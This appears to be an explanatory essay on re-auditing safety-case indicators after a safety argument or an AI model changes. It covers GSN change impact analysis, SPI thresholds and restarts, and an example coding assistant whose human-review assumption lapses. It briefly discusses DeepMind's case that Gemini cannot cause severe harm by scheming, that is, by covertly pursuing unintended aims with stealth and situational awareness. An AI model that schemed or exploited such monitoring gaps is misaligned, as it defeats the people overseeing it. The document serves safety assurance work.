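# Re-auditing safety indicators after a safety argument or an AI model changes

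## Safety arguments, their indicators and what a coverage audit checks

A safety argument is a structured set of claims, assumptions and evidence meant to show that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The argument and its evidence are set out in a safety case, a document that British railway, nuclear and defence engineers have written for decades. They write most of it before the system starts operating, so it relies on predictions. Kelly and McDermid argue in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that for this reason alone, a safety case will almost certainly need updating later, even if nobody changes the system. Britain's railway regulations of 1994 already required operators to revise a case "whenever it is appropriate", but Kelly and McDermid found that rules of this sort gave little advice on how to do it.

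AI developers have begun to write safety cases too. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes the argument as having two branches. The first is that such harm would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The second is that Gemini lacks at least one of these, based on test results.

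### How engineers lay out an argument

Many engineers draw their arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, publishes the reference text, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, a claim is a goal, and a reference to a piece of evidence, such as a test report, is a solution. A strategy describes the reasoning that leads from a goal to the smaller goals beneath it. The smaller goals are sufficient for the larger one only when taken together. Context specifies what the words in a goal refer to, such as a particular list of hazards. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support, and a justification explains why the author thinks a step is acceptable. One type of arrow runs from a goal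 to whatever supports it, and another runs from a goal to its context and assumptions. SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true.

Kelly and McDermid give an example with three levels of claims. The top claim is "Control System is Safe". It is supported by the claims that the engineers have sufficiently addressed all the hazards of the control system and that they developed the software to an integrity level (a grade of rigour) that fits those hazards. The hazard claim has two items of context, the analysis that produced the list of hazards and the risk targets that define "sufficiently". This claim divides into a third level, with one claim for each of three hazards. Formal verification, a mathematical check of the design, supports the claim that hazard H1 cannot occur. Fault trees, which calculate the probability of a failure from the probabilities of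 its causes, support the claims that set numerical limits on H2 and H3. The software claim divides into one claim for the primary part of the system and one for the secondary part, with audits of tools and tests as evidence.

SCSC's sample assumption, that the engineers have identified all credible hazards, would fit this example well. If a fourth hazard turns up in service, the claims about H1, H2 and H3 can all remain true while the claim above them fails. An engineer can follow the arrows to trace such a failure upwards, using rules that Kelly and McDermid give.

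### Indicators

Some assumptions in a safety argument become false even if nobody changes the argument, the design or the code. For example, the argument for a train may assume that the driver acts on a warning buzzer, but Kelly and McDermid point out that a driver who hears the buzzer too often may learn to cancel it by reflex. Detecting this requires measuring what drivers do, and an indicator ties that measurement to the argument.

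Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, build an indicator from a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the amount of operation over which the metric is measured. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along the runway using a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensors. The safety target is one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations, so the metric is the number of departures, the threshold is one, and the exposure is a million taxi operations. If a tenth of all taxiing takes place at dusk, in poor visibility and on a wet runway, the indicator for those conditions allows one departure in 100,000 operations. Denney and Pai attach indicators to both claims and assumptions.

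The car industry uses a related term, the safety performance indicator (SPI). UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, published by the standards organisation UL, requires SPIs. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, report that an SPI is defined as a metric, backed by measurements, that developers compare with a threshold "to condition a claim" in the safety case, so that the claim depends on the result. That wording leaves out exposure, such as distance driven, which Koopman and Kane (2021) include when they explain the definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*. If a manufacturer has allowed for one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres and one car has such an incident, only the whole fleet's record can show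 whether it was the one allowed for or the start of a trend. Koopman and Kane also insist on a threshold and a claim. If a camera misses 1% of objects, that figure becomes an SPI only once somebody has decided how many misses are tolerable and which claim depends on the answer.

Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators count things that tend to come earlier, such as a fail-safe that activates unexpectedly. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. Denney and Pai's illustrative figures give a good reason for this. In their example, an operator who wants aircraft off the runway sooner lets the neural network keep control for longer before a backup takes over. The indicator for this handover allows two failures in ten taxi operations, but the change raises the number to four, and the estimated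 chance of a runway departure rises by about half. The operator then relaxes the emergency braking too, and the estimate reaches 2.4 in 10,000, which is above the target and about fifteen times the original estimate. At that rate, a fleet would still have about a 79% chance of completing 1,000 taxi operations in those conditions without a runway departure, in which case the lagging indicator would show no change.

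A breached SPI is stronger evidence about a claim than an SPI within its threshold. According to Ratiu and colleagues' account of UL 4600, a breach means that the claim is false, but a claim can also be false while its SPI is within the threshold, because an SPI catches only some of the ways a claim can fail. "False" seems too strong for an indicator based on counts, because counts vary by chance. If the true rate were exactly one runway departure per million operations, about 26 of every 100 stretches of a million operations would still have two or more. It is safer to treat a breach as evidence against the claim and require someone to find the cause. An SPI within its threshold supports the claim in proportion to how much operation it has covered.

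### What a coverage audit produces

A coverage audit checks which claims and assumptions have a working indicator and which need one but lack it. Ratiu and colleagues would call coverage sufficient if the lagging indicators registered every incident, loss and near miss of the whole system, the leading indicators gave people time to act, and every important part of the argument had an indicator. They acknowledge that this is hard to show. A safety case is too large for every claim to have an indicator, and they suggest watching for losses that occur without a breach lower down in the argument, since each one points to an indicator that was missing or too weak.

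The closest published procedure to a coverage audit is probably the one Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) propose in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*. They go through a safety argument element by element and ask which foreseeable event in service could defeat each one. For each event, they specify what to monitor, the criterion for judging it, and the trigger at which it counts as evidence against the argument. Their simplified example is the object detector of a self-driving car. For the claim that the detector meets its safety requirement, they monitor missed detections across the fleet. For the claim that the test platform represents the real vehicle, they monitor reports of changes to the vehicle. They also include software updates to the detector among the events to monitor.

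The product of a coverage audit is a list. Imagine a company with a coding assistant that proposes changes to the software of a payment service. The assistant is a language model inside a scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and permissions. An audit of its safety argument might contain these rows:

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
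| Claim: the assistant's changes do not cause serious outages | At most 1 serious outage per 100,000 merged changes | Working (lagging) |
| Claim: the assistant rarely proposes a harmful change | At most 5 proposals rejected as harmful per 10,000 | Working (leading) |
| Assumption: an engineer reads each change before it goes live | None | Needs one |
| Assumption: the tests before release resemble the real tasks | At most 20 tasks of an untested type per 1,000 | Not working: nobody has collected the data since March |

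The gap in the third row also makes the indicator in the second row unreliable. Engineers who stop reading changes also stop rejecting them, so the indicator stops signalling problems even if the changes are no better.

Each row links a sentence of the argument to data from a running system. The list therefore holds only for the wording the auditors started from and the configuration that produced the data. A configuration is the exact combination of model version, fine-tune, scaffold, tools and safeguards in use. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further on extra data. UL 4600 requires developers to keep SPI data linked to the configuration item on which they collected the data. Kelly and McDermid similarly define the argument as the sum of its requirements, reasoning, evidence and context at a given moment.

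Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the "AI model" in DeepMind's published safety case was the language model alone or also included scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. Unless DeepMind clarifies this, nobody outside the company can say whether the safety case still holds after Gemini is given a new tool.

### Four kinds of change

The wording of a claim or an assumption can change while the system stays the same. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so its reviewers adopted their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. If DeepMind added a definition like that to the case, it would change the claim without changing how Gemini behaves, and a threshold chosen with a different idea of severity in mind might no longer fit the claim.

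Companies that build on another firm's model do not always choose when a new version replaces it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers may update proprietary models without notice, so a system's owner cannot count on freezing the configuration it assured. At the payment company, last month's figures for rejected proposals might come from a model that is no longer running, and the table above would look the same.

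Fine-tuning keeps the base model but changes its behaviour through further training. The payment company might train its assistant on the company's own code so that it follows the house style. That purpose is narrow, but experiments are needed to determine whether the effect is equally narrow, and the tests cited in the safety argument were run before the training.

A scaffold or tool change alters what the trained model can reach or do without changing the model itself. If the company lets the assistant merge small changes by itself, the assumption that an engineer reads each change becomes false. That was the one assumption with no indicator, so the first sign of trouble may well be an outage.

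Anyone who has to keep an audit up to date needs to know how to find the indicators that a given change affects without going through the whole argument again, and whether people can do this work as fast as AI systems change. UL 4600 tells developers to consider their SPIs when they analyse a software update, but its vocabulary comes from vehicles, and applying it to language models is a further step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) listed when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment as an open research problem.

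The review of DeepMind's case took six people about a day a week each for three months, or roughly four person-months for one safety case about one model. The reviewers were new to the argument and had little contact with the developer, so people who already know an argument should be able to re-audit it faster. The time saved depends on how much of the old audit they can safely keep.

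## Rules for tracing a change through a safety argument

Engineers can keep part of an old audit only if they have grounds to believe that the change did not affect it. They use change impact analysis to look for those grounds, identifying the parts of a safety argument that the change may have made false, outdated or unsupported. Most published methods start from what changed and follow the links between parts of the argument. They differ in how far they follow those links and how much they leave to an engineer's judgement.

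### Damage and recovery

Kelly and McDermid developed their method after reading the literature and talking to safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. They found that engineers had trouble recognising when an innocuous-looking change mattered, tracing knock-on effects, and justifying how much of a safety case to reopen. Often nobody had written down the assumptions behind a claim, so engineers had to investigate to find out whether a change mattered.

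The process has five steps. In steps 1 to 3, the damage phase, the engineers find out what a change may have broken. In steps 4 and 5, the recovery phase, they repair it.

1. Recognise the challenge. A regulator may add a requirement, a designer may replace a component, or a part may fail in service more often than the safety case predicted.
2. Locate it in the argument. The engineers find the requirement, evidence or context that the change calls into question and put a cross through it in the diagram.
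3. Trace the impact along the arrows to the claims that may depend on the crossed-out element.
4. Choose a repair. The engineers can weaken a requirement, restrict the context (for example, by allowing the system to operate in fewer conditions) or produce more evidence.
5. Carry out the repair, working down from the highest damaged claim until every claim rests on evidence again.

A component added to repair one claim may undermine the evidence for another, so the engineers have to take the repair through steps 2 and 3 as well.

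In step 3, a changed goal, strategy or solution challenges its links to the claims it supports, to whatever supports it, and to its context. The links to its support are easy to forget, but after a claim is reworded, the smaller claims beneath it may no longer be enough to establish it. A change to an item of context or an assumption reaches further, because in GSN the context of a claim also applies to everything below that claim. The change therefore challenges the claim and all the claims, strategies and solutions under it, and each of these can pass the challenge on.

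In the control system from the previous section, revising the list of hazards puts the whole argument in question. The revision challenges the hazard claim, the claims about H1, H2 and H3 beneath it, and all their evidence. It also challenges the software claim, which refers to the same list because the required integrity level depends on the hazards.

Much of that may be a false alarm. If the revision only corrected the description of H2, the formal verification of H1 is as good as before. Kelly and McDermid call everything the rules reach the potential effect of a change, and they leave it to a safety engineer to determine the actual effect. They also suggest recording the reason for each decision that a change had no impact at some point, since a wrong decision there can hide the rest of the damage. Their software tool prompted engineers to consider each potential effect but left the decisions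 to them. ExplicitCase, the tool documented in fortiss' *Assurance Case Maintenance*, works in much the same way. When an engineer marks an element as challenged, it turns red, and the elements that the change might reach turn yellow for the engineer to review.

### A flawed timing tool in a reactor

Kelly and McDermid work through an example from a nuclear reactor. The computer that trips the reactor must respond in under 5 seconds. Part of the evidence that it does comes from static analysis, which finds the slowest path through the code without running it and gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds. More comes from timing tests, in which the longest response took 2.4 seconds. After the safety argument is accepted, someone discovers a flaw in the static analysis tool.

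The engineers put the cross on the timing analysis results. The challenge then spreads to the claim that the analysis found the worst path, to the figure of 2.7 seconds, and potentially to the 5-second claim. They can reasonably stop there, because the tests still support the 5-second claim with 2.6 seconds to spare.

The engineers could leave the damage alone, though the argument would be weaker. They could also save the repair for a later batch of changes, or replace the static analysis with some other argument. Kelly and McDermid think that rerunning the analysis on a corrected tool is probably best, since nothing else was wrong. When the engineers search for side effects, they find one assumption that must still hold for the rerun, which is that the timings for the processor's instructions are correct. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, the engineers restate the 2.7-second claim and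 point the evidence reference to the new results. They don't need to reword the 5-second claim or the claim about how they did the analysis.

The 5-second claim still holds partly because of its safety margin, the gap between what a claim requires and what its support shows. Kelly and McDermid compare a margin to a car's "crumple zone" because it absorbs a change before the change reaches the claim above. The new result reduces the margin by 0.2 seconds, to 2.1 seconds.

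Diverse evidence also helped, since the tests could support the claim while the analysis was in doubt. This works only if the flaw does not affect both. Two test suites for a language model would offer little diversity if another model graded both, because a grading error would spoil both results. Diverse evidence is also better at making up for missing evidence than at resolving a contradiction. If the corrected analysis had found a path that takes 5.1 seconds, the tests could not have upheld the claim, because they might never have exercised that path.

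The arrows also leave out some dependencies. Engineers often take the failure rates in a fault tree from a separate study of how each component fails, but GSN has no arrows between pieces of evidence. Kelly and McDermid tell engineers to resolve such dependencies before tracing.

### An algorithm that marks every element

In *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017) turned these rules into an algorithm called GSN Impact Assessment (GSN-IA). It marks each element of the argument "revise" if the wording may need changing, "recheck" if the element may no longer be true or valid, and "reuse" if it stands. For example, an argument might claim that a car door opens when the software calls a function with a certain name. If a programmer renames the function, the claim needs revising. If a programmer changes how the door opens, the wording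 still makes sense, but somebody has to recheck whether the claim is true. The basic algorithm assumes that every revised element also needs a recheck.

GSN-IA takes the following inputs:

- models of the old system and the new one;
- the safety argument for the old system;
- trace links, which connect each element of the argument to the parts of the system that it refers to;
- a list of changes, sorted into added, deleted and modified parts.

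It also needs a slicer, a program that takes some parts of a system and finds every other part that a change to them could affect.

The worked example is a power sliding door. A control unit opens or closes the door only when the car is travelling at 15 km/h or less. A redundant switch on the power line independently cuts power above that speed. The designers then remove the switch. Claims B1 to B6 support the safety goal for the door.

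| Line | What the algorithm does | Sliding door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Keeps the trace links that are still valid for the new system | Drops the links to the switch |
| 2 | Slices the old system from the deleted and modified parts | Finds the switch and the control unit connected to it |
| 3 | Slices the new system from the added and modified parts | Finds nothing, as the designers added and modified no parts |
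| 4 | Follows trace links from all these parts to the argument and lists what it finds for recheck | Reaches B2, about the control unit, and B3 to B6, about the switch |
| 5 | Follows trace links from the deleted and modified parts alone and lists what it finds for revision | Reaches B3 to B6 and their four solutions |
| 6 | Spreads one step from each element on the revise list and adds the neighbours to the recheck list | Reaches neighbours of those eight elements |
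| 7 | Spreads upwards from the recheck list until it finds nothing new | Reaches the claims above |
| 8 | Writes the marks, with revise taking priority over recheck and reuse for everything else | 8 revise, 4 recheck, the rest reuse |

Line 6 uses rules adapted from Kelly and McDermid's, under which a reworded claim affects its neighbours above and below, and reworded context affects everything that inherits it. Line 7 spreads a change only upwards, from evidence to claim and from claim to larger claim, because doubt about whether a claim is true gives no reason to doubt the evidence beneath it.

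Kokaly and colleagues also propose a formula for the work that the marks create:

Cost = K_V × (Σ(1 + n) + s) + K_R × r

The estimated effort to update a safety argument is K_V × (Σ(n + 1) + s) + K_R × r, where K_V is the effort for one revision and K_R is the effort for one recheck. The sum runs over the claims and context items marked for revision, and n is the number of system names to revise in each. The number of solutions and strategies to revise is s, and r is the number of elements to recheck. In the door example, the four claims to revise contain 3, 3, 6 and 2 such names, and s and r are both 4. With K_V set at 2 units and K_R at 1, the total is 2 × (4 + 4 + 7 + 3 + 4) + 4 = 48 units. Kokaly and colleagues chose these values of K_V and K_R for illustration and did not measure them on engineers.

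### Six ways to reduce false alarms

GSN-IA marks claims conservatively, so Kokaly and colleagues add six techniques that remove unnecessary marks. One technique links individual names within a claim to the system, rather than the whole claim. When the switch is removed in their example, only the words "Redundant Switch" in each claim need attention, and the effort falls from 48 units to 28. They calculate a reduction only for this technique.

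Another technique records which sorts of change matter to each claim. Suppose the door software has two states, "open" and "closed", and gains a third, "stuck". A claim about what happens when the door is open can stand, but a claim about what happens when it is not closed cannot, because "not closed" now includes "stuck". An expert has to record the relevant sorts of change correctly for every link, and one wrong entry can make the algorithm miss a damaged claim.

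If a parent claim needs only one of its supporting claims to be true, doubt about one of them need not cast doubt on the parent. If a programmer only renames a component, a claim that mentions it needs new wording but doesn't need to be rechecked. If new tests show 100% accuracy where the old ones showed 90%, a claim of 90% accuracy can stand.

The last technique uses the integrity levels of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, which run from A to D, the most rigorous. While the door had a redundant switch, the designers could split a level C requirement into level B for the control unit and level A for the switch. Without the switch, the control unit has to meet level C alone. The claim about the control unit is worded the same, but its old evidence may not be rigorous enough, and the engineers might have to add tests that compare the code with the design model.

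### What the soundness proof assumes

A method for tracing a change is sound if it flags every element the change affected, and precise if it raises few false alarms. A method that marks every element "recheck" is sound but saves no work. Kokaly (2019), in *Managing Assurance Cases in Model Based Software Systems*, therefore considers sound method A better than sound method B if B also flags everything A flags.

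Her thesis proves by contradiction that the general algorithm behind GSN-IA is sound. Suppose the algorithm missed an affected element. That element must refer to a changed part, in which case the trace links would catch it; refer to a part that a changed part affects, in which case the slicer would catch it; or depend on another affected element, in which case the rules for spreading through the argument would catch it. So the algorithm cannot have missed it.

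The proof assumes that the original argument is acceptably complete and correct, that the slicer finds every dependency, and that every reference to a part of the system has a trace link. The last assumption looks like the weakest in practice. In the sliding-door example, the algorithm marks B1 "reuse" because B1 has no link to any component. But the sample wording that Kokaly and colleagues later give for B1 is a claim about the speed signal that one control unit sends to another. If the real claim is similar, a link is missing and B1 needs a recheck.

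Assumptions about people are particularly easy to leave unlinked. The payment company's assumption that an engineer reads each change doesn't mention any part of the software, so somebody would have to link it to the setting that controls whether the assistant can merge changes by itself. Without that link, the algorithm would mark the assumption "reuse" even when the company changed the setting.

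The proof covers parts that the designers modify or delete, but not all the effects of parts they add. GSN-IA can detect some effects of a new component on existing claims, but it cannot detect that the argument now needs a new claim. This gap is a problem for AI systems because developers often give models new tools. The algorithm might flag the old claims about what an assistant can reach, but it would not detect that the argument lacks a claim about misuse of the new tool.

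GSN-IA also treats every claim as either true or false and leaves degrees of confidence to future work, so the three marks cannot record that a claim has become less certain. The reactor's 5-second claim could stay true throughout, but the argument for it was weaker while one of its supports was missing. Similarly, engineers' confidence in a claim such as "the assistant makes at most 5 harmful proposals per 10,000" depends on how much data they have. If a change makes half of that data stale, the claim may still be true but much less certain.

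### Checking versions automatically

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) proposes a simpler check that a computer could run automatically. Each piece of evidence carries a manifest, which lists the inputs used to produce it and their version numbers. If the manifest for an analysis lists version 1.0 of the system design and the current design is version 1.1, the check flags the analysis as out of date.

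One example is a system that estimates how much fuel is left in a heavy vehicle, where running out can disable the steering and brakes. The engineers simplify the software by moving the work of one thread (a part of the program that runs alongside others) into another. They update the claims about what the threads do, but forget that an earlier analysis of whether the threads could get stuck was based on the old design. Searching the manifests turns up the outdated analysis.

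If the manifests also recorded what went into each input, the search could follow a chain of evidence, such as from a component's life tests to a study of how it fails and then to a fault tree. GSN has no arrows for these links, so manifests would fill one of the gaps that Kelly and McDermid identified. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate had not built or tested such a tool when they published the idea.

For a language model, a manifest for a test result could list the model version, fine-tune, scaffold, tools and question set. This would extend UL 4600's rule that developers link indicator data to a configuration item, but it fails if a supplier changes a model without changing its version number. The check can also show that an input has changed, but it can't distinguish a corrected typing error from a complete redesign.

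### Arguments for whole families of products

A product line is a set of versions of the same software with different features. With n optional features, there can be 2^n different products, so an assistant with ten optional tools could have up to 1,024 configurations. Analysing the argument for each one separately would be impractical. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025) instead build one argument for the whole product line in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, with labels that show which products each part applies to. After a change, a single analysis must mark the argument for each product the same way a separate analysis of that product would.

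They redefine the marks as verdicts. Reuse means the analysis has shown that a claim still holds, revise means it has shown that the claim no longer holds, and recheck means it has shown neither. The analysis first moves down the argument to check whether each step of reasoning still works for the new system. It then moves back up from the evidence, giving each claim the worst mark among its supporting claims and the reasoning that connects them. This is stricter than Kelly and McDermid's approach. If the 5-second claim in the reactor example rested on a step that joined the timing analysis and the tests, the claim would inherit any doubt about the timing tool, even though the tests alone could support it.

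The method partly solves the problem of additions to a design. Suppose an argument has to show that a medical device always reaches a safe state after an alarm, with a separate claim for each alarm, and the designers add another alarm. If the engineers built this part of the argument from a formal template, the tool can rebuild it for the new design, detect the missing claim and mark the step "revise". If they wrote the step by hand, the tool marks it and everything below it "recheck". In a safety case written in ordinary prose, the tool would therefore mark every step "recheck".

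Some of this work has machine-checked proofs. Murphy and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify their earlier framework for building such arguments, and they give written proofs for the newer change analysis. *PLACIDUS* (2024) also used Lean, for the safety arguments of product lines, but left maintaining the proofs as a product line evolves to future work. A product-line version of a change impact algorithm with much the same inputs and marks as GSN-IA also has Lean proofs, which show that analyzing the whole product line at once gives the same result as analyzing each product separately. The proofs do not show that the trace links are complete, so a link missing from the analysis of an individual product will also be missing from the analysis of the whole product line.

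### When retraining changes everything at once

All these methods save work by showing where a change's effects stop. For example, the slicer can find that the redundant switch is connected to one control unit and not to the headlights. A neural network has few such boundaries, because its behaviour comes from many numerical weights that training adjusts together, and engineers usually cannot identify the weights behind a particular claim. To be safe, the slicer has to treat the whole network as a single part. After any retraining, a sound method therefore marks every claim about the network's behaviour "recheck", along with all the claims above it.

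Kokaly noticed the same problem in cars. Her example is the claim that 99.5% of collisions at 80 km/h will not kill a passenger. This claim depends on the whole vehicle, so her algorithm flags it after any change, even to the colour of the headlights. Many claims about a language model are like this. The claim "The assistant rarely proposes a harmful change" depends on everything the model has learned, so no trace link could narrow it down to a component.

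Some of the algorithm's marks may be warranted. New headlights leave a car as strong as before, but training a model on a company's code might change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. How many of the marks are false alarms depends on how far the effects of training spread, which only experiments can show.

Engineers can arrange a safety argument so that retraining affects only one layer of it. *The missing link* (2021) does this for the software that recognises objects around a self-driving car. The perception task determines which claims the argument contains, so they stay the same when the developers retrain the network. Only the claims that limit how often the network makes each type of error depend directly on it. After retraining, the developers test the network again on the same data, and a computer recalculates the limits higher up in the argument. *Facilitating Change Implementation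 for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) describes a related method, which turns each piece of evidence into a number or logical formula so that a search can find what no longer holds.

With this approach, the same number of behavioural claims need a recheck, but each recheck takes less work because nobody has to reconsider the reasoning and most of the work is running tests. However, the list of errors is fixed in advance. Retraining might make the network worse in a way that nobody thought to list, and the old tests could miss it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore calls for repeated tests that show the same performance as before, and also for evidence that retraining has not introduced unintended behaviour, which is much harder to produce.

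The same approach could work for DeepMind's argument about scheming, although nobody seems to have tested it there. The claim that severe harm would require both stealth and situational awareness is about the threat, not Gemini, so a new version of the model doesn't seem to affect it. The claim about Gemini's own abilities needs new test results for every version. A new tool is less straightforward, because it might let the model cause harm with less stealth than DeepMind originally assumed. DeepMind would then have to recheck the claim about the threat as well, even if the model had not changed.

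## What a changed claim does to the indicators attached to it

After a claim is marked for revision, recheck or reuse, its indicators still need a separate review, because an indicator can go wrong in more ways than a claim can. An indicator has a metric, a threshold, an exposure, a link to a claim or assumption, and data from one configuration. A change can invalidate any of these without affecting the others.

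Denney and Pai mention replacing, modifying and adding indicators, but they leave the principles for doing so to future work. The parts of an indicator suggest six possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the indicator | The claim stands, and the change could not have affected what the metric counts |
| Change its threshold | The metric still counts the right thing, but the limit has moved |
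| Keep its definition and restart its data | The claim and threshold stand, but the old data come from a configuration or from conditions that no longer apply |
| Redefine it | The metric no longer counts what the claim is about |
| Retire it | The argument no longer relies on the claim or assumption |
| Add a new one | The argument has a new claim or assumption whose failure someone could observe, and no existing indicator covers it |

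Data already collected for an indicator can still be used after its threshold changes. If the payment company decides to tolerate 3 harmful proposals per 10,000 instead of 5, it can immediately compare last month's count with the new limit. If the company redefines the indicator, it usually has to start collecting data again, unless its records are detailed enough to recount the old cases under the new definition.

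An indicator may need redefining even if its claim hasn't changed. Once the payment company's assistant can merge small changes by itself, the count of rejected proposals covers only large changes, but the claim and the threshold are worded as before. An engineer who follows the marks on the argument would recheck the claim, but might check it against that count, which no longer measures it.

Retiring an indicator is justified only if the safety argument no longer relies on the claim the indicator is attached to. A long run without a breach doesn't establish that. Proposals to retire an indicator deserve some suspicion, because one that has never had a breach costs money and looks useless. If the argument gains a new assumption, the auditors can repeat Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's procedure on that assumption alone.

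### Changing a threshold or a metric

Some thresholds are calculated from test results, so they can become outdated when a model is retrained. Denney and Pai's limit of two failed handovers in ten taxi operations is an example. In their flight tests, the handover from the neural network to the backup failed 8 times out of 32, an average success rate of 0.75. They set the threshold one standard deviation higher, at about 0.825, and convert this to at least 8 successes in 10 operations. Suppose engineers retrain the network and the handover then fails in only 4 of 32 tests. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.93, or at most one failure in ten. The claim that the handover works need not change, but an engineer who kept the old threshold would allow twice as many failures as the method does.

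*Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a set of slides by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), gives a rule for recalculating thresholds during operation. If an event has occurred m times in N missions, its estimated probability is p = m/N, and the threshold for the next k missions is t = k × p. Operators change nothing while the number of events in those k missions stays at or below t, rounded to the nearest whole number. If it goes higher, they recalculate p with the new missions included and use it to set the next threshold.

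With 2 events in 1,000 missions, the threshold for the next 500 missions is 1. If 4 events occur in those 500, p rises from 0.002 to 0.004 and the threshold for the following 500 becomes 2, so the system's worse performance loosens its limit. To guard against this, the method in the slides also includes recalculating the probability of the accident itself and comparing it with the safety target. If the probability exceeds the target, operation stops. If it has risen but remains within the target, the operator either improves a safeguard or accepts the risk. Using the threshold rule without this comparison would let each breach raise the next limit.

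Redefining a metric can hide a problem in a similar way. When the operator in the taxiing example lets the neural network keep control for longer, Denney and Pai advise against redefining a "failed handover" to match the new practice. Under the original definition, the metric still counts departures from the requirement in the original safety case. A looser definition might have removed some of the four failures from the count, along with the sign that risk had increased. This suggests that a change in practice is not enough to justify a new definition, and that someone should first change the claim and defend that change in the safety argument.

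### What a restarted indicator should display

AdvoCATE, the tool that Denney and Pai are building, shows indicators in a table, coloured green where the threshold condition holds and red where it doesn't. After a restart, the failure count is zero, which is within any threshold. Unless the tool also checks the exposure, an indicator with no data could appear green on the day of a release.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, avoid this by describing confidence in a claim with three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In their standard setting, n observations leave an uncertainty of 2/(n + 2), which is 1 with no observations and 0.02 after 98. A restart therefore increases the uncertainty without counting against the claim. They suggest increasing an indicator's uncertainty over time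 if it rarely gets new data.

They demonstrated their method on a simulated traffic cone detector. The indicator registered a violation whenever the detector missed at least half the cones in a video frame. Belief in the claim dropped promptly after violations and recovered slowly. Some uncertainty remained after a short night-time drive because it produced too little data. They did not test replacing the detector with a new version.

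Herd and Heinemann also distinguish indicators by how they get new data. Some update continuously during operation, some after an event such as a major software release, and others at a scheduled review. After a change, a continuous indicator will get new data automatically, but a yearly judgement about whether the test data resemble real use stays out of date until somebody repeats it.

### What UL 4600 requires when software changes

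Ratiu and colleagues identify the two rules in UL 4600 that cover this. Prompt 14.6.2.2 makes developers consider updating their SPIs when they analyse a software update, and note 9.1.4.6.3 ties SPI data to a configuration item. The prompt is about whether an indicator's definition is still right, while the note helps developers see whether its data are current, so a developer who satisfies only one of them could still have a useless indicator.

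Neither requirement, as Ratiu and colleagues describe it, contains a rule for choosing among the six outcomes. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) listing of the 2023 edition, the standard's requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add to the lists of prompts. In their own argument, Ratiu and colleagues add the goals that developers update SPIs after changes to the safety case, the system or its environment, and that they put the SPIs under configuration management.

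UL 4600 also highly recommends comparing what leading indicators predicted with what lagging indicators later recorded, and recalibrating the leading ones. That comparison needs repeating after an update. The payment company may have learned from the old model's mistakes that five rejected proposals per 10,000 coincide with very few outages, but a new model might make mistakes that are less frequent and harder to spot.

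For AI systems, Lee and colleagues offer a template for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer shows that a formal procedure controlled the update, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that rolling SPIs stay within limits set beforehand. They also require timestamps on the evidence and a trace back to earlier versions. These details matter because five days after an update, a rolling 30-day count still contains 25 days of data from the old version. If there are only a few safety tests, the comparison will often fail to show a significant difference even if the new version is worse.

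Jaradat and Graydon propose version numbers for claims as well as evidence, which could help with the timing. An indicator could then be labelled with both the version of the claim it serves and the configuration its data came from.

*Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of AI agents that produce documents, websites and software, recommends first invalidating all the evidence and approvals that depend on what changed, then restoring them selectively. It warns that stale evidence can otherwise look current. For indicators, this approach would mean treating the affected data as stale until somebody gives a reason to keep them. The survey finds too little evidence across different kinds of product to settle on one mechanism for tracking the dependencies.

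### Checking that the argument and its indicators match

Denney and Pai want the argument and its indicators to stay consistent, and they outline a formal definition of that consistency. They call the indicators, metrics and raw measurements, together with all their links to the safety case, a safety measurement basis. They assume that the argument starts from each accident the system must avoid and works back through the causes. At every level, it claims that the causes are as rare as stated and that the barriers, the safeguards between a cause and an accident, are effective. The indicators attach to these claims.

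Two mappings connect the argument to the measurement basis. F extracts the indicators associated with an argument. G takes a set of indicators and builds a skeleton argument with a place for each one. Denney and Pai require two conditions, in which the semicolon means "and then" and I stands for getting back what one started with.

- **F;G ≤ I.** Start with an argument, extract its indicators and build a skeleton from them. The original argument must contain all the reasoning in the skeleton, though it may contain more. In plain words, the argument gives a reason for every indicator.
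- **G;F = I.** Start with a set of indicators, build the skeleton and extract the indicators again. The result must be the same set, with nothing lost or added. Denney and Pai intend this to ensure that every part of the argument that engineers can quantify has its place among the indicators.

After a change, an auditor could apply F to the revised argument and compare the result with the indicators already in use. An existing indicator that is missing from the result is a candidate for retirement. One that appears only in the result needs to be added, and one that appears with a different number needs a new threshold.

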